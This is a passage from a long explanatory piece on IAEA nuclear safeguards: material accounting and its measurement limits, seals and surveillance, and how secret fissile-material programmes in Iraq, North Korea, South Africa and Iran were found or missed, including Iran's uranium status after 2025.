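Inspectors have to check the figures that go into this sum. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, measure a random selection of containers, watch workers take samples, and send duplicates of those samples to other laboratories. They also check the calibration of scales and instruments, since everyone who relied on a faulty scale would get the wrong figure. They may not operate equipment themselves, so they have to ask the plant's staff to do it.

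The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a network of 26 qualified laboratories that analyse samples in addition to the agency's own laboratories. The agency also jointly runs an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho, Japan's unfinished reprocessing plant.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. If inspectors measured the contents in March and find the seal intact in June, they can carry the March figure forward. They used to send the agency's standard metal seals back to Vienna for examination, but they can check a newer type on the spot. Cameras cover places where workers move fuel, and in some storage areas a laser curtain detects anything that crosses a boundary.

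At the end of the cycle, the IAEA sends the state a statement for each balance area, with the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) and the limits of accuracy of that figure. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's governing board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that the state has diverted material. The board only has to find that inspectors are "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion.

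### Counting fuel at a reactor

At an ordinary power reactor, the operator's inventory is mostly a list of fuel assemblies, and counting them involves no measurement error. The assemblies spend a few years in the reactor and then go into a storage pool. In a 1977 Oak Ridge study that Cochran cites, one used assembly yielded about 5 kg of plutonium, so a state would have to remove two to get a significant quantity. Each used assembly is several metres long and so radioactive that workers have to move it with cranes, under water or behind heavy shielding.

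Inspectors must also check that the objects in the pool are real fuel. Used fuel gives off a faint blue glow under water, called Cherenkov light, which inspectors look for with special viewers. The IAEA has approved a partly autonomous floating robot for this work. The robot can also help show whether someone has removed some of the rods from an assembly.

Counting the assemblies doesn't show exactly how much plutonium they contain. Operators calculate that from the power the reactor has generated. An error in the calculation matters only once a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and someone measures the plutonium for the first time.

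The IAEA's model agreement allows more routine inspection at plants where plutonium must be measured than at reactors, where fuel can be counted. The limit for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium, it is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is larger, where E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year therefore has a limit of about 2,700 inspector-days, over fifty times the limit for a reactor.

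### Measurement error and the alarm threshold

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to produce roughly eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A long-standing estimate puts the uncertainty of a reprocessing plant's annual material balance at about 1% of throughput. At Rokkasho that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so 50 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) could result from either measurement error or diversion.

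Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, setting the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg, gives a false alarm in 5% of years when nothing is missing. An actual loss of 132 kg would still escape half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the reported figure below the threshold as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

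smallest loss detected with 95% probability = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for other losses.

| Plutonium actually missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

A yearly balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, because such a loss raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. Kuperman and colleagues report a similar detection limit of 246 kg for a plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the operator would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's plutonium throughput.

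Lowering the threshold would catch more diversions but also cause more false alarms. Each alarm may require stopping the plant to search for the missing material, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore them or even switch the system off. The advisory group recommended a detection probability of at least 90% to 95%, with false alarms below 5%. The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot meet this standard for a single significant quantity at such plants, and it adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal" based on what instruments could detect.

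Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in a 1990 paper on whether safeguards at such plants were effective that the operator could improve the odds of detecting a loss by striking a balance every week. Each balance would then cover only about 154 kg of plutonium. One percent of that is 1.5 kg, and 3.29 times 1.5 kg is about 5 kg, so the abrupt loss of a significant quantity would be detectable.

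That calculation leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant, which doesn't shrink when balances are more frequent. An operator also can't empty the plant every week, because a full inventory takes about a week. The alternative is to measure the material in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs, which is less accurate. Weekly tests also produce more false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the plant would have a 93% chance of at least one a year. A thief or a state taking 150 grams a week would stay well below the weekly threshold, though inspectors could look for a run of small losses.

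### Two shortfalls at Tokai

Material at Japan's Tokai nuclear site has at times appeared to go missing, and explaining why can take a long time. In the first case, about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up by the mid-1990s inside the equipment of a plant that made mixed-oxide fuel. This was "holdup", powder that sticks to the inside of glove boxes and machinery. The operator eventually cleaned out the equipment and recovered most of the plutonium.

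Holdup is a common cause of MUF. Kuperman and colleagues note that powder collects in cracks, corners and pores, and that operators may have to dismantle the equipment to find it all. Instruments can estimate the amount from outside, but a 12% error in measuring 70 kg of hidden powder is 8.4 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

The second shortfall was at the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003, the Japanese government reported that over some 25 years the plant had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel sent to it should have contained. The official explanation was that some of the plutonium had gone into waste, some had decayed into americium, and reactor operators had overestimated how much was in the fuel.

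All three explanations are plausible, and the IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted any plutonium. But 206 kg over 25 years averages about 8 kg a year, which is one significant quantity. A consistent overestimate adds up over time instead of canceling out as random errors tend to, and an investigator looking only at the total can't distinguish it from a slow theft. Both Tokai explanations missed the IAEA's deadlines by a wide margin.

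### Checking an enrichment plant

Uranium enters and leaves a centrifuge plant as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. Inspectors weigh the cylinders and measure the share of uranium-235 in the uranium. Enrichment separates isotopes without creating or destroying any, so the uranium-235 in the feed should equal the total in the product and the tails, after allowing for changes in the amount held inside the plant.

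Weighing a cylinder of pure material is easier than measuring plutonium in dissolved fuel, but enrichment plants handle very large quantities. A plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year could make about 640 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment, containing nearly 29 tonnes of uranium-235. One significant quantity at this enrichment is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 0.26% of the total. Inspectors would need a material balance accurate to within about 0.08% to detect the loss of that amount with 95% probability.

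A good material balance also can't show what the centrifuges are doing between visits. In the early 1980s, six countries (Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States) worked out an inspection scheme for centrifuge plants. According to Miller's account, which Cochran quotes, some checks take place outside the centrifuge halls. Others require access to the halls at times the operator can't fully predict, under procedures that protect the design of the machines.

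Surprise is useful because inspectors are at the plant on only a few days of the year. If an operator spent 30 days making HEU and inspectors visited on 12 random days in the year, the chance of at least one visit falling in that period would be about 64%. If the operator knew the dates in advance, all 12 visits might miss it. The IAEA's model agreement allows unannounced inspections, but only as a supplement, and asks the agency, where practicable, to tell the state in general terms when to expect them.

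Protecting secrets can hinder inspections. Kuperman and colleagues describe how inspectors arriving at Brazil's Resende plant in 2004 found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil said it was protecting its technology, and the two sides agreed on a way to inspect the plant later that year.

Swipe sampling has improved these checks more than anything else. Inspectors wipe surfaces near the centrifuges with small cloths. A laboratory then measures the enrichment of single particles, because an average over the whole cloth could hide a few highly enriched particles among many ordinary ones. According to Miller, confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect illicit HEU production rose dramatically after the agency introduced the method in 1995.

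Inspectors can't tell from a particle how much material a plant made, and they may not be able to tell when it was made. The IAEA and its partner laboratories are working on ways to determine the age of uranium particles. Swipes also can't reveal whether a plant is making more low-enriched uranium than its operator declares, because the extra particles look the same as the permitted ones. In 2005 Cochran, again citing Miller, reported that the IAEA could not verify a centrifuge plant's true capacity and so could not detect such overproduction, which could provide feed for a secret plant.

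Newer instruments narrow that gap. The United States has given the IAEA an unattended system that measures the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder of feed, product or tails. Inspectors can also analyse uranium hexafluoride samples at the plant without first shipping them to a laboratory. Both make it harder to misreport a cylinder that passes through the declared measuring point, but inspectors still depend on cameras and surprise visits for any cylinder that does not.

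### Can other evidence make up for weak accounting?

Miller's criticism concerns measurement. His 1990 paper assumed an uncertainty of about 1% for a reprocessing plant, and Kuperman and colleagues point out that the IAEA was still using that figure in 2001. Cochran reached a similar conclusion, estimating that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. With a pilot plant a tenth of the size, it would take about a year.

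Cochran also argues that even with perfect measurements, inspectors could detect a diversion too late. The one-month goal for separated plutonium and HEU is longer than the 7 to 10 days that a state might need to make components from metal. He says that shortening the goal to a week would not help much, because the IAEA's staff would still have to write a report, its board would have to consider it, and the Security Council would have to respond. Inspections are even less frequent than the goal requires because of limited money and resistance from member states.

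The IAEA supplements accounting with other measures. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as "of fundamental importance" and seals and surveillance as "important complementary measures". The agency has since added instruments that follow material through a plant as it operates. The plan for the mixed-oxide fuel plant that Japan is building at Rokkasho relies heavily on unattended measurement, with the data sent straight to inspectors. The IAEA has already built four measuring systems for the plant's glove boxes, the kind of equipment where plutonium collected at Tokai. In Canada, software now helps to review camera images at seven facilities.

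These measures can catch a diversion that falls within the measurement error. An operator who removed 8 kg from an 8-tonne plant would barely affect the yearly MUF, but might have to break a seal, pass a camera or draw down a tank at the wrong time. It is hard to calculate how much these measures add, because cameras record movement rather than mass. Kuperman and colleagues accept that seals and cameras help but consider them no substitute for better accounting, because they can't cover the pipes, pumps and valves that make up much of a reprocessing plant. Instruments that monitor the process itself address this objection better than cameras do.

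Monitoring does little to address Cochran's second argument. An alarm within hours would come about a month sooner than the current goal requires, but a state that had prepared everything else could still finish its weapon components before other governments agreed on a response. That is a reason to limit how many states have separated plutonium or HEU, even if inspectors can measure the material well.

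The agency also works out the routes each state could take to get weapon material, estimates how long each would take, and concentrates inspections on the shortest and most sensitive routes. In states where it has found no undeclared activity, it can reduce some checks at declared plants, on the reasoning that diverted material would have to go through a hidden plant that inspectors would probably find.

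Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors can count on finding hidden facilities. The evidence on detection supports them, at least for small centrifuge and reprocessing plants. The case for relying on detection is weakest for separated plutonium, which a state needs only a workshop to turn into metal components. It is stronger for used fuel at an ordinary reactor, because the state would also need to hide a reprocessing plant.

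### The scale and cost of the work

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, three times as many as in 2018.

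The IAEA counted 3,011 field checks in 2018, and the number has hardly changed since, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. By 2023, according to IAEA figures, safeguards covered 235,939 significant quantities of material at 1,367 facilities and other locations. The regular safeguards budget that year was €162 million, up 17% in five years before adjusting for inflation. Extra contributions added €28 million, bringing the total to about €800 for each significant quantity.

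Equipment is a large part of the expense. In mid-2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items in use in Vienna and 59 states, which had cost more than €259 million. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than governments have been contributing. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, an appeal for resources published in January 2026, lists a rising workload and continuing budget constraints among the agency's main challenges.

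## How undeclared production has been found or missed

States that made fissile material in secret, or tried to, mostly did so at undeclared sites, where inspectors had no inventory to check. The IAEA uncovered one such case itself, in North Korea in 1992. In most others, the first evidence came from foreign intelligence services, defectors, an exile group or the government responsible, and inspectors then worked out what the state had done. Since June 2025, the agency has also lost track of material that Iran had declared, including enough 60% enriched uranium for about ten bombs.

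### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. About twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and checked that the HEU fuel for Iraq's research reactors was still there. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they confirmed that it was.

Other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, housed part of a secret enrichment programme. Iraq had begun it in the early 1980s, after Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that France was building there. Its engineers worked mainly on electromagnetic enrichment, which the United States had used in the Second World War and most specialists considered obsolete. They later worked on centrifuges too, with foreign help.

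After Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right in April 1991 to go anywhere in the country. They had a defector's account and American satellite images to guide them. On 28 June a team near Fallujah photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away parts of enrichment machines, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Nine days later Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium, work it had kept hidden for about nine years.

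In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to extract the HEU from its inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb. Coalition bombing in January 1991 ended the effort before Iraq had recovered any HEU. Iraq's enrichment machines had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium by then, so the inspected fuel was its fastest route to a weapon. Inspectors visited about every six months, so they might have discovered the loss only after Iraq had finished the bomb's metal components.

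The negotiators who drafted the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s gave inspectors few means of looking for hidden plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports two explanations from specialists. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find such plants, and they thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle on their own. Baker notes that the specialists offer little evidence for either explanation. If negotiators did make the second assumption, it became less reliable as centrifuge technology spread.

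### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, in a single run in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories abroad, which could determine when the plutonium had last been reprocessed.

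Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so a freshly separated batch has almost none. If Am and Pu are the numbers of atoms of americium-241 and plutonium-241 in a sample, and t is the number of years since separation, then approximately

Am / Pu = e^(0.0485 × t) − 1.

The ratio is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single run in 1990 should have left plutonium of one age, but the laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste that North Korea said came from the same run.

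The samples showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. Estimates ran from very little to enough for one or two bombs. To narrow the range, inspectors needed to examine the rest of the waste. American satellite photographs showed two sites near the plant where North Korea seemed to have stored it. In February 1993 the IAEA's governing board saw these photographs and backed a "special inspection" of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

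Inspectors found the contradiction within a few months, partly because North Korea had let them into the plant where it had done the work. Its officials had apparently not realised how much laboratory analysis of dust from the plant could reveal.

### Reconstructing past production

South Africa made HEU at a plant near Pretoria and built six bombs while it was outside the treaty. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991, and declared its HEU without saying what the material had been for. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the weapon-design documents.

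By then inspectors had spent more than a year checking whether the plant had made more than South Africa declared. They went through its operating records and calculated how much uranium-235 the product should have contained, given the amounts in the feed and the tails. An early calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, which further work with the records and the tails largely resolved. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared HEU was consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa wanted the agency to believe its declaration and let inspectors visit any site they asked to see.

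Records can be forged, so in 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed checking them against physical evidence in old plants, which he called "nuclear archaeology". The method works best on reactors built from graphite blocks that stay in place for the reactor's whole life. Graphite contains traces of other elements, and passing neutrons gradually change their isotopes. Suppose one isotope of an element absorbs neutrons readily and another hardly does. If R₀ is the original ratio of the first to the second, R is the ratio today, and σ measures how readily the first isotope absorbs neutrons, then the total neutron exposure is

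Φ = ln(R₀ / R) / σ.

The same neutrons turned uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. With samples from many parts of the graphite and a computer model of the reactor, analysts can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime, probably to within a few percent. They still need to know whether the operator used some of the neutrons for something else, such as making tritium for weapons. At enrichment plants, the main physical evidence is the tails, which are less informative because a plant can produce different combinations of reactor fuel and HEU and leave the same tails.

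An error of a few percent is tolerable for a small programme. If a state had made 500 kg of HEU, a 2% error would be 10 kg, less than one bomb's worth. But the same percentage error would be 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities, for a state that had made 100 tonnes of plutonium.

The US government has published its own "inventory differences", its name for material unaccounted for. In 2012 the Department of Energy reported that its records and measurements of plutonium since 1944 disagreed by 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities, out of about 112 tonnes produced or acquired. The country had produced more than 1,000 tonnes of HEU, for which the difference was 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, or 128 significant quantities. The department attributed the differences mainly to measurement errors, poor estimates of early waste and material stuck in equipment.

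This was an honest accounting by a government with full access to its own plants. Foreign inspectors would struggle to do better, so they could not rule out that a large nuclear-armed state had hidden enough material for hundreds of bombs.

### The Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol, the IAEA's main response to Iraq's undeclared nuclear program, requires a state to declare much more than nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The list includes uranium mines and mills, certain research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make equipment such as centrifuges, closed plants, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Under it, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had been walking past.

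Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. At those locations, according to Baker, they generally have to start with samples and may use other instruments only if the samples leave the question open, and a state that cannot provide access may offer a nearby location instead.

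The Protocol also permits wide-area sampling once the IAEA's board approves it, but there is no public sign that the board has done so or that the agency has ever used the method.

To find suspicious sites, the agency relies mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which Baker considers irreplaceable. The Protocol makes these tips more useful by letting inspectors check them on site. Inspectors in turn give intelligence services credibility they lack, because other governments are more likely to believe an international agency's sample analysis than an accusation based on secret evidence.

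Tips can be wrong. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned, found no evidence of this, and told the Security Council in March 2003 that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. Their own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

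Cooperation with intelligence services can also make a state less willing to admit inspectors. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, promised in writing that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

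The Protocol is voluntary. Baker counts 132 states that had it in force alongside a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2021. The IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities. It does not conclude that a state has no undeclared material or activities unless that state has the Protocol in force.

### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Western intelligence services probably knew of it already. In December independent analysts published satellite images and identified the site as a likely enrichment plant. When the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003, he found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls intended for tens of thousands more.

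Building Natanz without telling the agency was not in itself a violation, because the rule then in force for Iran normally required a state to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Stronger evidence of a violation came from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there until August 2003 and renovated the building before then, but the swipe samples still picked up particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas, which it should have reported. It had started the centrifuge programme in 1985, 17 years before the exile group's announcement.

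Some uranium particles found at Iranian sites were highly enriched. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and after examining Pakistani centrifuge components, the IAEA accepted that this was probably true of most of the particles. Finding a particle of HEU at a site is therefore strong evidence that someone made HEU, but not necessarily that the site's owner did.

After Natanz, Iran agreed to a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. In 2007 Iran said it was returning to the older rule, but the agency did not accept this. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, probably because it had learned that American, British and French intelligence services knew about it. Four days later the three countries' leaders announced that the plant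 was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence services had been watching it for some time.

Fordow was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Each of Iran's early machines did roughly one separative work unit (SWU) a year, so the plant could have done less than 3% of the enrichment work needed to fuel one large power reactor. But if fed with 5% enriched uranium, it could have made nearly three bombs' worth of HEU a year. Unlike Iraq's programme, Fordow was discovered before it had enriched anything, and inspectors were visiting when enrichment began in late 2011.

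### North Korea's enrichment plants

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. In November 2010 officials at Yongbyon showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and two colleagues a hall that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. American intelligence had suspected for years that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but the images did not show that there were centrifuges inside.

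This was the first of three times that North Korea disclosed an enrichment site, according to ABC News' *North Korea unveils another nuclear plant*. In 2024 it published photographs of a second plant, which analysts matched to a site at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Some researchers had identified Kangson as an enrichment plant in 2018, but others disputed this until the photographs appeared.

Outside analysts noticed the third plant well before North Korea officially unveiled it. Beyond Parallel (2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, dated the start of construction at Yongbyon to mid-December 2024. By early June 2025 the outside was complete, and Grossi told the IAEA's board that the building resembled the one at Kangson. In April 2026 Beyond Parallel (2026) reported that work inside seemed to be continuing. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*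 (Davenport, 2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 state media published pictures of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, without naming the place.

The IAEA confirmed the location by comparing those pictures with satellite images taken during construction. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* summarises the agency's report of 28 August, which describes two floors with room for up to 28 cascades, groups of connected centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January.

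Estimates of the number of centrifuges in the new plant differ by a factor of two. One expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimated about 4,600. A study by VERTIC, a London verification group, estimated about 9,184, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. Both estimates start from 28 cascades but differ on how many centrifuges each cascade contains, about 164 in the first and 328 in the second. That number is hard to judge from a few official photographs.

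The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that VERTIC estimated the country's total enrichment capacity at 90,900 SWU a year. That would be enough for about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or 15 bombs at 25 kg each. The estimate assumes that all the centrifuges exist, work well and make weapon material, none of which outsiders can check.

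The new building was relatively easy to spot because analysts already watch Yongbyon closely and knew what Kangson looked like. They have since seen another extension go up in about six weeks, this time to the original plant there, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). A plant elsewhere would be harder to find. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister said the North was running four enrichment facilities, but the IAEA has publicly identified only three, including one then still under construction. If the minister was right and was counting separate plants, the location of at least one is not publicly known.

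### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a report to its board dated 4 June 2026, gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock. On 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 9,040.5 kg as uranium hexafluoride gas and 834.4 kg in other forms.

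| Enrichment of the hexafluoride | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. The other 8 kg is an estimate based on Iran's declarations and how its plants had been running.

The 60% material matters most because it needs little further enrichment. If the plant leaves tails at 20%, making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium takes about 44 kg of the 60% material and 56 SWU, little more than 1% of the work needed from natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could do this in about four days. The whole stock would be enough for ten bombs, the number Grossi gave in an interview quoted in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

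Inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its remaining work. It has since inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in June, September and October, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the agency's November report. Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel, so inspectors can't learn anything about the 60% uranium there.

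Much of that uranium may still be in tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored it before the attacks. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance and asked to check the contents, but Iran refused. Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the agency's June report gave much less detail about the material's location than Grossi had in interviews.

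Isfahan is also supposed to have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) describes a fortified tunnel complex that Iran is building quickly, 62 km from the Isfahan site. The Institute for Science and International Security, which identified the complex from satellite images, thinks it may be for missiles but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose.

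The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors no longer have the seals and cameras that let them rely on earlier measurements, so they have to find and measure everything again and work out what happened in between. If they recovered 397 kg of the 60% uranium, the missing 44 kg, enough for one bomb, might have leaked out during the bombing, be buried under rubble or be in a secret plant. Iran could blame the shortfall on the attacks, and inspectors would have difficulty disproving it. The agency expects rebuilding a full picture to be long and difficult, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

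The IAEA (2025) wrote that it could never fill the gap in its centrifuge records. Inspectors could compare a recovered stock of uranium with the June 2025 figure, but they have no reliable starting figure for the centrifuges.

In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though it did not find that any had been diverted. The board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, responded on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.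 By December 2026 inspectors had not checked the uranium enriched to 60% for about 18 months, although the goal was to check it every month.

### Baker's count of successes and failures

Baker compared how well verification had worked under non-proliferation agreements, American–Russian arms limits and test bans. In each group, he found no known major failures of the strongest widely used system, but some failures of its weaker predecessors. For non-proliferation, the strongest system is comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol. Safeguards without the Protocol missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

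He acknowledges that the public would not know about a violation that was hidden well enough. He doubts there are many, because states that build weapons usually want others to know, and because new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. Both arguments apply better to finished weapons than to a small enrichment plant kept in reserve. Israel and South Africa also built bombs without promptly announcing them.

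Past cases show how long a secret can last. All of those below involved members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Hidden work | Began | Exposed | First evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | about 1982 | 1991 | Defector, satellite images, access after the war |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | Exile group |
| North Korea's plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | IAEA samples |
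| Libya's centrifuge programme | mid-1990s | 2003 | Intelligence on the Khan network |
| Syria's reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran's Fordow plant | about 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence |

Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it began operating, so there was no heat for satellites to detect. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The Additional Protocol's clean record is partly due to how recent the Protocol is. If a state with the Protocol had begun a secret plant in 2015 and hidden it for 17 years, as long as Iran hid its centrifuges, the plant would not be discovered until 2032.

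The record also rests on very few cases. Baker himself calls the Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, with Iran as the only known case of a state pursuing weapons while applying it. A system that missed half of all violations would still have a one-in-two chance of catching the first, and a one-in-eight chance of catching all of the first three.

States can also avoid inspections under the Protocol. North Korea and Syria never brought it into force, and Iran applied it only provisionally, stopping in February 2006 and again in February 2021. Counting failures only while the Protocol applies leaves out what a state does after it stops applying it. Some of the record may reflect deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors to find a secret plant has a reason not to build one. But governments with nothing to hide are also the most likely to accept more inspections,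 and we cannot distinguish this effect from deterrence using the record.

Baker's finding about declared plants rests on more experience. He reports that in about 50 years of comprehensive safeguards, no government has tried to take a significant quantity of material from a plant they covered. This is true only if preparation does not count as an attempt, because Iraq was preparing such a diversion under its crash programme of 1990 when the bombing began.

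Baker also credits the Protocol with helping inspectors identify past undeclared work in South Korea and Egypt, though this was small-scale research and not part of a weapons programme. In Iran, inspectors used the Protocol to take samples at three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. Other states had alerted the agency to at least some of the sites. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that most of this undeclared work had ended by the early 2000s, although Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at one location until 2018. Finding traces of an old programme some 15 years after it stopped is weaker evidence that inspectors would find a new one in time.

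## Which nuclear agreements relied on controls over fissile material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on controls over fissile material, and so did the main agreements with North Korea and Iran. The United States and Russia also used such controls after the Cold War to dispose of material from old warheads. The treaties that limited their arsenals relied instead on counts of missiles, launchers and deployed warheads. Governments have discussed a ban on producing material for weapons since the 1950s, but they have never negotiated one.

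Fissile material is a practical basis for an agreement because no state can build a nuclear weapon without it. Making it takes months or years at fixed plants, so other governments may have time to respond to a violation. Negotiators can set limits in kilograms, and inspectors can measure the material in a civil plant without learning how anyone's warheads work. Two of these advantages disappear in states that already have nuclear weapons, because a government with a large stock can build more weapons without making new material, and inspectors can't freely measure material inside a warhead.

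### The Baruch Plan

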